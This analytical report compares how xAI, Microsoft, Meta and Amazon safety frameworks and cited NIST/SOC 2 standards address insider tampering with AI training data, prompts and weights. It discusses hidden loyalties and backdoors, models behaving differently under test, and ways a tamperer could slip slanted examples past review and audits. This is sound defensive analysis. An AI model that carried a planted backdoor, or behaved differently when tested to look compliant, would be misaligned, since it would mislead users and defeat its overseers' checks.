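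## December 2025 to 2026: revised frameworks and the first mention of tampering

Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI, Microsoft and Meta revised their frameworks. Meta became the first of the four developers to promise protection against insiders who tamper with a model, but the promise covers only the weights. xAI named insiders as a threat for the first time but did not say what they might do. Microsoft barely changed its security section, and Amazon appears not to have revised its framework since February 2025.

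| Revision | Earlier wording | New wording | Tampering by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Keep model information "from being stolen" | Adds three controls, including monitoring for "unauthorized transfer" | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | The same, with RAND's levels as a benchmark | Not mentioned |
| Meta, April 2026 | Prevent "hacking or exfiltration" | Prevent "exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors" | Covered for weights |
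| xAI, June 2026 | Keep model information "from being stolen" | An internal Security Goal that names "insider threats" | Possibly covered, in an unpublished document |

### xAI, December 2025: "transfer" without "modification"

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, has three sentences on information security. The first, about theft by a "motivated non-state actor", and the last, about distillation, come from the August framework with little change. The middle one is new. In it, xAI says that it encrypts its weights, restricts access by role and uses real-time monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer".

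Before this, xAI had not named any specific controls for its weights in a framework. Role-based access, in which an employee's permissions depend on their job, is the most useful of the three against tampering. It could keep a salesperson or a recruiter away from the training data. It's unclear whether it would have prevented the edits to Grok's prompt earlier that year, because xAI doesn't specify which systems the controls cover or whether an engineer whose role includes editing the prompt can do so alone.

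The monitoring is for transfers, so it wouldn't detect an employee who rewrites a line of Grok's prompt or adds training examples. "Transfer" almost certainly means copies leaving the company, because xAI mentions it right after encryption and just before a sentence about the "unauthorized proliferation" of advanced AI. A much looser reading could include someone copying a doctored checkpoint into storage.

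xAI states that this framework complies with California's SB 53. That law, as METR quotes it, covers "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". xAI's sentence has the second half of the pair and leaves out the first, along with any mention of internal parties. This doesn't show that xAI breaks the law, since access controls also give some protection against modification. But it is a surprising omission for a company that had announced an "unauthorized modification" of its own chatbot seven months earlier.

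The same document ends with a disclosure about training data under another California law, AB 2013. According to xAI, Grok learns partly through reinforcement learning that uses "human feedback, verifiable rewards, and model grading". This means people rate some answers, programs check others (for example, by running code), and a model scores the rest. An insider could change what Grok learns by giving the raters slanted instructions, editing a checking program or altering the grading model. xAI also writes that it "cleans, processes or modifies datasets" before using them, which gives staff another place to make a change. The security passage doesn't mention these training steps or the ways an insider could tamper with them.

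### xAI, June 2026: a Security Goal that outsiders can't read

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, no longer includes the sentence about theft. Instead, xAI promises to maintain "a documented Security Goal" and review it at least once a year. The goal will identify the attackers xAI wants to guard against, including skilled non-state actors, state-backed actors and "insider threats".

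This settles whether a "non-state actor" in the earlier versions could be an employee. The passage also no longer rules out tampering, because the word "stolen" is gone. An employee who secretly retrains Grok is an insider threat in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

However, the framework describes the goal without quoting it, and the description covers only who might attack. The internal document could define an insider threat as an employee who copies the weights onto a personal drive, and xAI's published description would still be accurate. Outsiders can't tell whether the document mentions training data or system prompts.

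xAI also gave something up. In December it claimed that its security standards were "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor. In June it called its standards "appropriate" and based them on NIST 800-171 and SOC 2, two widely used sets of security requirements, but no longer said what they would be enough to stop. The list of attackers is longer, while the promise about each of them is weaker. The sentence about encryption, role-based access and "unauthorized transfer" is still there, so the only controls that xAI names for its weights are the ones from December.

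In the June version, xAI writes that its measures protect the "security, confidentiality, integrity, and availability of personal data and user content". Here, "integrity" means that nobody should be able to alter a customer's account details or saved conversations. It doesn't refer to Grok's weights, training or instructions.

xAI also says it gives people only the permissions their work requires (least privilege) and reviews those permissions regularly. The statement appears in a paragraph about xAI's "AI services and processing systems", which probably include the software that assembles Grok's prompt. If so, fewer people should be able to edit the prompt than in early 2025, though anyone whose job is to write it still could.

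Three changes outside the security section might also help:

- xAI commits to investigating the "causes and effects" of critical incidents. In August and December 2025 it had said only that it "may" study what went wrong. It isn't clear whether a politically slanted prompt would count as critical.
- It lists "reviews of training data" among the ways it may gather information about a risk. A reviewer looking for the source of one problem could come across another.
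- It lists "model organisms" among its possible evaluation methods. These are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait so that they can study it. xAI could plant a loyalty in a test copy of Grok and see whether its own testers find it, much as Lamerton and Roger did with small models.

The second and third are optional, so xAI could ignore both and still follow its framework. The framework still lists system prompts as a safeguard, calling them "high-priority instructions" that enforce xAI's policy on refusing requests. Neither revision mentions the review of prompt changes that xAI promised after the "white genocide" incident.

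### Microsoft, February 2026: the same security section for more models

Microsoft's revision keeps the main phrases of the 2025 security section, including the promise about "insider threats" and the red teams "seeking to steal the model weights". None of the six entries in its change log is specifically about security.

Microsoft added the reference to RAND at the end of the main text, in a section about collaboration. It writes that for "unreleased model weights and critical infrastructure specifically" it uses RAND's security levels "as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements". Microsoft had already listed RAND's study among the guides it would draw on. It doesn't say there which level a model has to reach.

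This could weaken or strengthen protection against tampering. A team that used RAND's levels to decide whether security was good enough would get no credit for protecting fine-tuning data. But if Microsoft implemented the third level in full, it would gain a form of the two-person rule that its own framework lacks. "Critical infrastructure" might also include the machines that train models, although Microsoft doesn't define the term.

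The larger change is to which models get Microsoft's baseline protection. Microsoft gives it to every model it screens for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 one trigger for screening was pretraining that took more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft now screens any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model is risky enough for extra duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure, so the baseline probably covers more models than before. Microsoft still doesn't say what the baseline consists of.

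Microsoft also added a round of screening after post-training. The timing is sensible because an insider could most easily change a model's behavior during post-training. But the screening still measures general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering, which a hidden loyalty might not affect.

An insider could tamper with a model using far too little fine-tuning to trigger Microsoft's new screening rule. Microsoft screens a model again if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. Suppose the base model was trained on 9 trillion tokens. If each token takes the same computing power, the rule would apply above about 3 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. An employee who adds 5,000 examples of 600 tokens each adds 3 million tokens, one-millionth of that amount. The rule is meant to catch projects large enough to give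 a model new abilities, and it makes sense for that purpose.

Two other parts of Microsoft's 2026 text are more relevant. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so a developer who had tampered with a model couldn't keep outsiders away from it. Microsoft also now tracks "harmful manipulation", defined as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". xAI added a similar category in June. A model that someone had secretly trained to promote a politician would need this ability to do much damage. A test for it would measure how much harm a tampered model could do but wouldn't detect the tampering. Microsoft says it is still researching how to run such tests.

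### Meta, April 2026: "exfiltration or tampering"

Version 2 of Meta's framework, dated April 7, 2026, was renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In its section on evaluation and mitigation, Meta says it maintains a baseline of controls to protect weights from "exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors". This wording treats tampering as separate from theft and recognizes that employees could do either. None of the earlier frameworks from Meta, xAI, Amazon or Microsoft had linked tampering to insiders.

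The phrase clearly covers an employee who replaces the real checkpoint with a doctored one. It also covers someone who fine-tunes a model privately and saves the result as the official version, or who edits the weights directly. Meta could defend against all three by limiting who can write to the weights' storage and regularly checking the finished files against a recorded fingerprint. Meta doesn't say whether it takes either measure, because it doesn't describe the baseline.

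The promise also fills part of the gap that the 2025 version left for moderate-risk models, the ones Meta was most likely to release openly. The new table has almost the same vague entry for them, but the baseline applies to all frontier models that Meta releases "under this Framework", so it should protect an open model's weights until Meta publishes them.

### What Meta's wording leaves out

Meta's promise is about model weights. It doesn't mention training data, training code, reward signals, system prompts or filters.

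Meta could reasonably say that an employee who adds slanted examples to fine-tuning data is indirectly tampering with the weights. But a rule about who can write to the weights wouldn't prevent this, because the training system has permission to write to them. Changes to reward signals or training code would affect the weights in the same way. Editing a system prompt wouldn't change the weights, so the promise wouldn't cover an incident like Grok's.

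The sentence just before the promise is broader, saying that strong security is important during development to prevent "unauthorized access, modification, or exfiltration of the model". "Modification" of the model fits the slanted examples better than "tampering" with weights does. However, Meta calls such measures important without committing to them, and the measures it means are for "model weight security".

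Models that Meta never releases are another uncertain case. The baseline is for models Meta releases, and Meta distinguishes release from "internal deployment", in which only its own staff use a model. An internal model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped researchers build, even if no customer ever used the internal model. Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and share summaries with authorities where appropriate. Those assessments will rely mainly on monitoring and capability tests.

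### A vaguer limit on access

Meta's table of risk levels also changed, and not all the changes help against tampering.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for "a small number of experts"; prevent "hacking or exfiltration" as far as feasible and practicable; stop development | "Heightened access controls" that senior leaders oversee; prevent "tampering or exfiltration" as far as feasible and practicable; continue with mitigations |
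| High | Access for "a core research team"; prevent "hacking or exfiltration"; do not release | "Heightened access controls"; prevent "tampering or exfiltration"; deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Security depends on the release strategy | Security depends on the deployment strategy |

"Tampering" is a better word than "hacking" because it describes the result, so it also covers employees who log in normally. "Heightened access controls" is vaguer than the 2025 limits, which allowed only a core research team to open a high-risk model. The new wording means only that controls are tighter than some unpublished normal level, so the number of people who can change the weights could be ten or several hundred.

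The qualifier "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" still applies only to critical models. Meta promises to prevent tampering with high-risk models without any such condition. The commercial condition matters more than it did in 2025, when Meta planned to stop developing a critical model. Under the new version, Meta can go on training the model if it judges the catastrophic risk acceptable. Engineers would then be making legitimate changes every day, and an illegitimate one could go unnoticed among them. Requiring a second person to approve every dataset might delay an expensive training run. Meta could decide that this requirement was commercially impracticable and still be following its framework.

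Meta acknowledges some of this tension, writing that strictly limiting access to a critical model's weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more people need to work with the model. It says it will continue development only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Those safeguards concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they wouldn't necessarily make it harder for someone working on the model to alter it.

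A separate rule on modifications could let a small change go unchecked. When a minor round of fine-tuning increases a model's abilities in one of the dangerous areas, Meta presumes that the new version has the same risk rating as the old one. This saves Meta from repeating months of tests after every adjustment. But Meta requires a new public report only for significant updates, so the public would learn little about minor ones, which an insider could tamper with most easily.

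### No explanation in the change log

Meta said it would justify changes to its framework in a change log at the end. The entry for April 2026 covers the new title, the revised risk levels, the addition of loss of control, and new rules on governance and transparency. Its only mention of security is that the company will start security processes that match a model's rating. It doesn't mention tampering or internal threat actors.

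Meta hasn't publicly explained why it added the words. They may reflect a change in how its security staff think about insiders, or a lawyer may have matched the text to a statute. The rest of the document gives little support to the first explanation. Meta describes threat scenarios in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none involves an employee secretly altering a model. If Meta had come to see secret loyalties as a route to catastrophe, it would probably have included them in those scenarios.

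Outsiders may learn more from the reports that Meta promises to publish with each new frontier model. These will include an overview of its approach to weight security and its practices against "external or internal threats".

### Reports about the Chief AI Officer

The term "internal threat actors" does not exclude executives, but Meta gives its Chief AI Officer authority over most of the safeguards that would have to work against a malicious executive. The Chief AI Officer oversees evaluation and mitigation, helps set each model's risk rating, approves deployment and may supervise access to the weights of a critical model.

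Meta is also developing a way for employees to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they choose, with protection from retaliation. The Chief AI Officer will receive every report, and so will the internal governance function and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises. An engineer who suspected the Chief AI Officer of ordering a secret change would therefore be reporting it to the suspect and the suspect's subordinate. The internal governance function is the more promising recipient, and the board provides some oversight. A simple improvement would be to withhold each report from anyone it accuses.

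### A published standard of behavior

Meta promises to publish a model spec, a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave. The spec will cover honesty, following instructions and refusing requests, as well as values such as accepting shutdown and not seeking power through coercion. Meta will then test how closely the model follows the spec and publish the results.

A public spec of a model's intended behavior would make some tampering easier to recognize. If users had noticed in February 2025 that Grok was ignoring criticism of Musk, xAI could have replied that it had designed the bot that way. If a public spec required the model to treat public figures alike, users could point to the broken rule, and so could an xAI engineer who was unsure whether the behavior was intentional. Investigators could also compare the model with a fixed description instead of relying on people's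 memories of what was intended.

The spec would help much less against a hidden loyalty, because a model that follows every rule except when it meets one trigger would do well on tests of the rules. The spec's usefulness also depends on what Meta includes in it. If it doesn't cover commercial bias, nobody would have grounds under it to object when a model recommends the same supplier every time. The people who write the spec could also make an unwelcome change official by adding it, although they would have to do so in public.

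### Tests that the training teams can't see

Meta says that some of the evaluations that determine a model's risk rating "are held out from teams conducting training to reduce the risk of overfitting". Overfitting here means learning to do well on a particular test without becoming safer or more capable in general. The withheld evaluations cover dangerous abilities, refusals and propensities (how a model tends to behave when it has a choice).

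This separation could also hinder an insider on a training team who wants a model to help with certain harmful requests and still pass its safety tests. An insider who knows the test questions can train the model to refuse those and comply with others. Without access to the questions, they have to guess them and may guess wrong. The arrangement works like the separation of duties that OWASP recommends, with one group building the model and another judging it.

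Meta does give limits for two public tests as examples: a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also used, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by agents. Anyone at Meta can read about these tests and train a model to pass them. Someone planting a loyalty also doesn't need inside knowledge of the tests if its trigger is unusual enough, because test writers are unlikely to include it by chance.

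Meta's new work on loss of control may come closer to detecting such a change. One of its scenarios is that a model's performance in tests "consistently fails to predict deployment behavior". Meta has in mind a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently to look compliant, but the same mismatch could occur in a model with a backdoor. If Meta compares how a model behaves in tests and in real use, it might find a difference that an insider had planted, even if it was looking for something else. But the backdoor's trigger would have to come up in the conversations Meta monitors, and someone would have to consider that a person might have caused the difference.

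Meta presents the spec as a transparency measure and the withheld tests as a way to get accurate results. It does not present either as a defense against insiders.

### How far the law explains the new wording

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification. The EU's code of practice, in the wording METR quotes, covers modification only implicitly. Meta's new phrase closely resembles California's, so SB 53 is its most likely source, but the law did not lead xAI or Microsoft to add similar wording.

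Like the California requirement, Meta's text covers both changing a model and taking it, applies to both internal and external people, and protects only the weights. Meta also adopted the same threshold as the law for what counts as a frontier model, 10^26 operations. xAI and Microsoft both cite the law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), but neither promises to prevent modification. A law's wording can evidently influence a company's framework, but it doesn't do so reliably.

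The EU's code is the more likely source of xAI's Security Goal. xAI credits the code for its list of risks, and the June version uses the code's vocabulary throughout. METR (2025) provides an example framework, based mainly on the code, that suggests what a company writing for European regulators would include. It lists encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them and "insider threat mitigations". xAI now has similar measures, and a company can adopt them without saying that insiders might change a model.

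California's definition of a catastrophic risk may also explain why companies treat tampering as a detail of security, if they mention it at all. As xAI quotes the definition, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that slants its advice toward one supplier for years would almost certainly not qualify. A secretly loyal model that helped to seize power might qualify if it evaded its developer's control. But if the developer's chief executive had planted the loyalty, the model would be doing what the person in charge of it wanted, which might not count as evading control.

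### Amazon's unrevised text and Microsoft's draft code

Amazon describes its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as "a living document", but the February 2025 version, which doesn't mention tampering, still appears to be current in December 2026. Its wording is broader than Meta's new wording in one respect, because it covers guardrails as well as weights.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on how its models should behave, for public consultation. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It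 is separate from Microsoft's safety framework and doesn't yet add to the commitments there.

If Microsoft adopts the code, it could serve, like Meta's spec, as a public description that people can compare a model with. The code emphasizes human control, but an insider who tampers with a model is also a human controlling it. To help against insiders, such a code must specify who may direct or change a model and how the model or its operators can recognize those people. Even then, someone who can secretly alter a model's training can also alter how well it learns these rules.

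## What the cited security standards require about unauthorized changes

Microsoft and xAI write little or nothing about tampering in their frameworks, but both cite outside security standards that deal with unauthorized changes. Microsoft lists NIST 800-53, NIST 800-218 and SOC 2 among the best practices it will apply "as relevant and appropriate". xAI writes that it adopted security standards "based on" NIST 800-171 and supported by SOC 2 evaluations. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and SOC 2 is a type of security audit that accounting firms carry out.

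A company that applied these standards to its training data would have a good defense against an employee who adds slanted examples. Neither Microsoft nor xAI says in its framework that it does this, and under the standards each organization mostly decides for itself which systems and files to cover.

### NIST's catalog of controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a 492-page catalog of safeguards, called controls, that companies can choose to use. Each control is a short instruction, often with blanks for the organization to fill in.

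Several controls deal with changes to a system, and some are much more common in practice than others. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for US agencies, shows this in *Configuration Management (CM)*, which marks the controls that belong to each of three baselines, or standard sets of requirements.

| Control | What the organization does | FedRAMP baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
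| CM-5 | Restricts who can make changes | All three |
| CM-3 | Reviews, approves and records changes | Two |
| CM-3(1) | Uses software to block changes until someone approves them | One |
| CM-4(1) | Tests changes separately, looking for problems that include "intentional malice" | One |
| CM-3(7) | Looks back for unauthorized changes | None |
| CM-5(4) | Requires two qualified people for selected changes | None |

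The two-person control would protect best against a lone insider, but a cloud company can meet even the strictest baseline without it. NIST says that both people need enough skill to judge whether the change is correct, and that the organization should consider rotating the duty so the same two people don't get the chance to collude.

The catalog also has controls on separation of duties and on integrity checking, which uses tools to detect unauthorized changes to software and information. The organization chooses which duties to separate and which files to check.

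### Code and training data

NIST 800-218, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022), recommends protecting all forms of code from accidental or deliberate tampering. Its examples include recording which account made each change, signing changes cryptographically and having the code's owner approve changes "made to the code by others". Amazon's two-person rule for code would also cover changes the owner makes, which the last example leaves out.

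"All forms of code" includes settings that engineers store as code, so it probably covers a file of reward settings for reinforcement learning. It doesn't cover a dataset.

NIST filled this gap in July 2024 with a supplement, SP 800-218A. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extend the practice from code to "code and data". They recommend measures for most of the places where an insider could change a model:

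- Before using training data, developers check it for signs of poisoning and tampering and, where possible, verify where it came from. They also monitor stored data for changes.
- They store reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, separately from the data and from the model itself. Someone with access to the data then can't automatically alter the grading as well.
- They protect weights with measures such as hashes, signatures and approval by several people, and consider blocking all human access to them.
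- They continuously monitor activity in the training systems.
- They scan models for backdoors, and test a model again whenever they retrain it or add new data.

These recommendations are far more specific than anything in Microsoft's or xAI's framework, but they have gaps. Booth and colleagues suggest approval by several people for changes to weights but not to training data, where the employee with the slanted examples would be working. They don't cover the operation of deployed systems, so their advice would do little about an edit to a live system prompt like Grok's. The recommended scanning for backdoors is also hard to do, as Lamerton and Roger's failed audits showed.

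Booth and colleagues admit that developers can't yet track every aspect of how they collect and process data and train a model. They ask organizations to document whatever their secure practices don't cover. They also call the supplement "not a checklist" and expect organizations to leave out items that don't suit them.

### Does Microsoft cite the supplement?

Microsoft's framework does not name the supplement, although Microsoft revised the framework 19 months after NIST published the supplement. The framework introduces its list of standards with "such as", so Microsoft may still follow the supplement. But citing 800-218 alone doesn't bring in the supplement's advice on training data, because a company can follow the main document without using the supplement.

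Microsoft also gives no version number for 800-218. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision published in December 2025. Once NIST finalizes a new version, the meaning of Microsoft's reference could change even if Microsoft doesn't edit its framework.

The best evidence that Microsoft has thought about training integrity is a February 3 blog post that its framework links to. In it, Microsoft (2026) described how it is extending its Secure Development Lifecycle, its rules for building secure software, to AI, and wrote that training data and model weights need "protection equivalent to source code". If Microsoft took that literally and applied 800-218's source code practices to its training data, every dataset would have a history of who changed what, signed changes and an owner who approves other people's edits.

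The post's example of poisoning appears to involve an outsider and doesn't mention employees. A "cyberattacker" poisons a model that verifies people's identities, so that a picture of a raccoon with a monocle passes any identity check. An employee who prepares the data could do this more easily.

The sentence about source code comes from a passage explaining why AI is hard to secure, and Microsoft sets no rule there. The post lists six areas of new guidance: threat modeling, monitoring of AI systems, protection of AI memory, agents' identities and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown. None specifically covers control of changes to training data, although threat modeling could include poisoning and model publishing could include an approval step. Microsoft promised details in the following months. It acknowledged that model updates and other changes "outpace traditional review processes",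 which leaves less time for testing.

Microsoft gives its cloud customers more concrete advice. It tells them to keep a central register of each model's origin and approvals, verify models with hashes and scan them for backdoors. It also recommends that different people develop, review and deploy a model. Microsoft may well follow this advice when training its own models, but the advice doesn't commit it to doing so.

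### xAI cites a standard for keeping secrets

The standard that xAI cites, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), has a narrower purpose. It sets out what US agencies should require of companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, to keep that information confidential. Ross and Pillitteri started with a medium-strength set of controls from 800-53 and removed those not directly related to confidentiality, along with some others.

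Change control remained after the cuts, presumably because a careless change to a system can expose the information on it. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 03.04.03*, a compliance publisher's summary, says the company must define which types of changes need control, review proposed changes, and approve or reject them after considering their effect on security. A reviewer following this requirement would check whether a change might allow unauthorized access or expose information. Slanted training examples do neither, so the reviewer could approve them and still meet the requirement.

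This requirement doesn't include the two-person rule. The Art of Service matches the rule to SP 800-172, a separate NIST publication that xAI doesn't cite.

800-171 covers only the parts of a company's systems that handle the government information or protect those parts, and it allows the company to isolate them and exempt everything else (Ross and Pillitteri). Most of the data xAI uses to train Grok isn't government information, so the standard, read strictly, might not cover the training systems at all. xAI seems to apply it more broadly, since it next describes how it encrypts its weights. But if xAI is treating the weights as the sensitive information, it is using a standard whose purpose is to keep them secret.

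SOC 2 is more promising because its change management criterion covers how a company authorizes, tests, approves and documents changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Since the criterion includes data, it could apply to changes to a training dataset. xAI cites a Type II evaluation, in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, usually several months, and not just whether they existed on one day.

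### One change to a dataset, step by step

Suppose a developer applies these ideas in full to a fine-tuning dataset of 20,000 examples. An engineer wants to add 400 examples to correct the model's poor advice about buying office equipment, but 60 of them subtly favor one supplier.

1. The engineer files a request that identifies the dataset, explains the reason for the change and gives the source of the new examples. Nobody can edit the approved dataset directly, so the engineer can't skip this step.
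2. A reviewer reads the examples and trains a test copy of the model on the whole revised dataset. The reviewer compares its answers with the old model's, looking for deliberate bias as well as mistakes.
3. A second qualified person, who didn't write the examples, approves or rejects the change.
4. The company computes a hash of the approved file, signs it and records who requested, reviewed and approved the change. The training system accepts only files with a valid signature.
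5. Months later, an auditor compares the data used in each training run with the signed records, and reads a sample of the changes.

This process works best against an employee who tries to bypass it, because the training run won't start on a file that someone changed after approval. If customers later complain about biased advice, investigators can look up every change that mentions the supplier. To do this they need the old data, which Booth and colleagues suggest keeping where feasible.

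The review requirement works less well against an employee who follows it. In this case the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the tampering, because 15% of the new examples favor the same company. An engineer who spread the 60 examples over 20 requests of 400, three at a time, would be much harder to catch. The final audit could help, but only if the auditor looked at all of one person's changes together.

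### When the dataset isn't on the list

The process can also fail at the first step of CM-3, which is to "determine and document the types of changes" that need control. Suppose the company's list includes server software, network settings and product code, but not training data. The same engineer could then add the 400 examples to the dataset without a request, reviewer or signature, and without breaking a rule. An auditor who checked the listed types of change would find them all properly approved.

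Reward settings are even easier to leave out because only some of them are code. A company could strictly control changes to a number in a code file but let anyone on the team rewrite the guidelines for the people who rate answers.

A security team might have sensible reasons for such a list. NIST notes that development and test systems need "greater flexibility" than systems in live use, and training is part of development. Researchers may try dozens of datasets in a week, and most of the resulting models are never used outside the laboratory. Requiring two approvals for each experiment would badly slow the work, and tired reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them.

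This flexibility does little harm for ordinary software, because engineers can review the finished code before release, but they have no comparable way to read what a finished model learned from its data. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt experiments but require approval and signatures for all data that goes into a model the company plans to release or use for its own important work. Before releasing a successful experimental model or using it for such work, the company would have to retrain it from approved data or review the data it was trained on.

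### "Based on", "informed by" and certified

How much a citation commits a company to depends on the words around it.

| Wording | Example | What it tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by a standard | Microsoft applies 800-53 and 800-218 "as relevant and appropriate" | Microsoft considers the standard and chooses which parts to use |
| Based on a standard | xAI's security standards, "adopted based on" 800-171 | xAI started from the standard and may have changed or dropped parts |
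| Audited | xAI's SOC 2 Type II evaluations | An accounting firm tested certain controls on a certain system |
| Certified | Microsoft products certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard | An outside body found that a defined part of the company met the standard |

Microsoft could let one employee edit a dataset alone without violating any sentence in its framework. If challenged, it could reply that it had not judged the relevant control appropriate there. If xAI did the same, it could reply that its own standards differ from 800-171 on that point.

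Audits and certificates are stronger evidence, but they cover only the systems within their scope. In a SOC 2 audit, the company's management describes the system, and the auditor tests the controls on that system. If xAI's description covers only the service that delivers Grok to business customers, the auditor may test who can change the service's software but not who can change the training data. xAI doesn't give the scope of its evaluations or the auditors' findings in its framework.

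Microsoft keeps a public catalog of the standards its products meet, but a certificate for a cloud service doesn't show how Microsoft trains its models unless it covers the training systems. A certificate under one standard also doesn't necessarily prove compliance with another. NIST publishes tables that match its controls to those in ISO 27001, but warns readers not to infer that the standards are equivalent.

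Even an audit with the right scope could miss a single act of tampering. If a company made 2,000 changes to its datasets in a year, one of them malicious, and the auditor picked 25 at random, the chance of picking the malicious one would be 1.25%, and the auditor would still have to recognize it. If the auditor picked from a list of approved requests, the sample could not include a change that bypassed the approval process. xAI said that someone made the "white genocide" edit by circumventing its review process. To find such a change, the auditor would have to start from the system's own log of changes and look for any that had no matching approval.

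Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential. A business customer of xAI could therefore ask for the report and check whether the system description includes training data, reward settings and system prompts.

### Does citing a standard import its controls?

There is a reasonable case that Microsoft's citation of 800-53 brings training data under change control. A safety framework is a short document, and a company cites a standard to avoid repeating hundreds of pages of detail. Microsoft has also run change control on ordinary software for many years, and its security staff would probably find it odd to leave a valuable dataset out of it. On this reading, Microsoft's framework already covers much insider tampering through 800-53, and its statement about source code confirms that the company means to protect training data in the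 same way.

Arguably, none of the citations binds Microsoft or xAI to anything specific about training. Microsoft chooses which practices are relevant, and NIST lets it choose which changes to control. The two-person rule is optional at both stages. The standard xAI cites starts from confidentiality, and the scope of xAI's audit is unpublished. Both companies could leave training data out of change control entirely, and their current descriptions of their security would still be accurate. RAND's security levels, which Microsoft also cites, don't address this because they concern theft.

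The second reading better describes what the companies have promised. The first reading has some value as evidence of what they do, more for Microsoft than for xAI, because Microsoft has at least written publicly that training data needs the same protection as code. Either company could settle the question by adding one sentence to its framework that commits it to treating training data, reward settings and system prompts as controlled items that no one can change alone.

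## 2025 and 2026: reported practice and outside assessments

The reports companies publish with new models are the main public evidence of whether they follow their frameworks. Meta's reports on its Muse Spark models name tampering as a risk and list measures against it, but those measures protect only the weights. Amazon's and xAI's evaluations mostly cover their models' capabilities and behavior. The main outside assessments don't score protection against tampering separately.

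### Meta's measures against tampering

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 28, 2026, has more than 150 pages, and less than one of them is about security. Meta writes there that it wants to reduce "systemic risks of tampering and theft", and it lists five measures:

- It keeps a central inventory of model weights that tracks where they are from the start of development, and it looks for copies that nobody has registered.
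- It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to higher scores.
- It limits who can read the weights and who can write to them.
- It monitors for "unauthorized access, tampering or theft" and investigates what it finds.
- It studies potential attackers and uses the results to improve its security.

The limits on write access are the most useful of these measures against an insider. Separate read and write permissions could let a researcher study a model without being able to replace it. The inventory could also expose a doctored model that someone had trained privately and left in company storage. It might miss one that an insider saved over an approved checkpoint, because Meta mentions tracking each file's location and classification but not a fingerprint of its contents.

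Because Meta scores individual checkpoints, some protection can begin during training, before Meta has rated the finished model. Meta says only that the scores depend on "a range of factors". If they depend mainly on capability, early checkpoints will score low and get weaker protection, even though a change made at that stage may last into the finished model.

Meta said in its framework that these reports would cover its practices against "external or internal threats". The five measures could work against both, but the security section doesn't mention employees or other insiders. It also doesn't describe controls on training data or training code, so it doesn't fill the gap in the framework's promise.

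Meta released two more reports that summer, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) in June and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. The security section in each is two sentences long, repeats the phrase about tampering and theft, and refers readers to the April measures. The repetition makes sense because Meta released the models within weeks of each other and probably kept them on the same systems. But Meta had promised that its reports would include "any limitations we're still working to address", and it names none in any of the three security sections. It also doesn't say there whether anyone has tested the measures.

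In the April report, Meta promises that when it tries out future models on users before release, it will report "any relevant incidents during development or deployment". Outsiders could eventually learn more from this. An attempt to alter a model's training would be an obvious incident to include, although Meta decides what is relevant.

### Meta's tests assume that the attacker is a user

Meta left "malicious fine-tuning scenarios" out of its April tests of Muse Spark because it assumed attackers would not have access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for the public, who can use the model but can't retrain it. Some Meta employees can retrain it, so the tests don't show how easily one of them could train it to behave harmfully.

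For its tests, Meta also made a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. An insider who could connect a product, or one customer's account, to this version would remove those refusals without training anything. Meta's inventory should help it track the file, but Meta would need a separate check on which version each product uses.

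The system prompt is another gap. Meta tested Muse Spark with a minimal prompt and its Meta AI assistant with the prompt that users get. It warned that the assistant's results apply only around launch, because the system behind it "may go through frequent updates". An insider could hide a change like the ones to Grok's prompt among those updates. The security measures are for weights and don't cover these updates.

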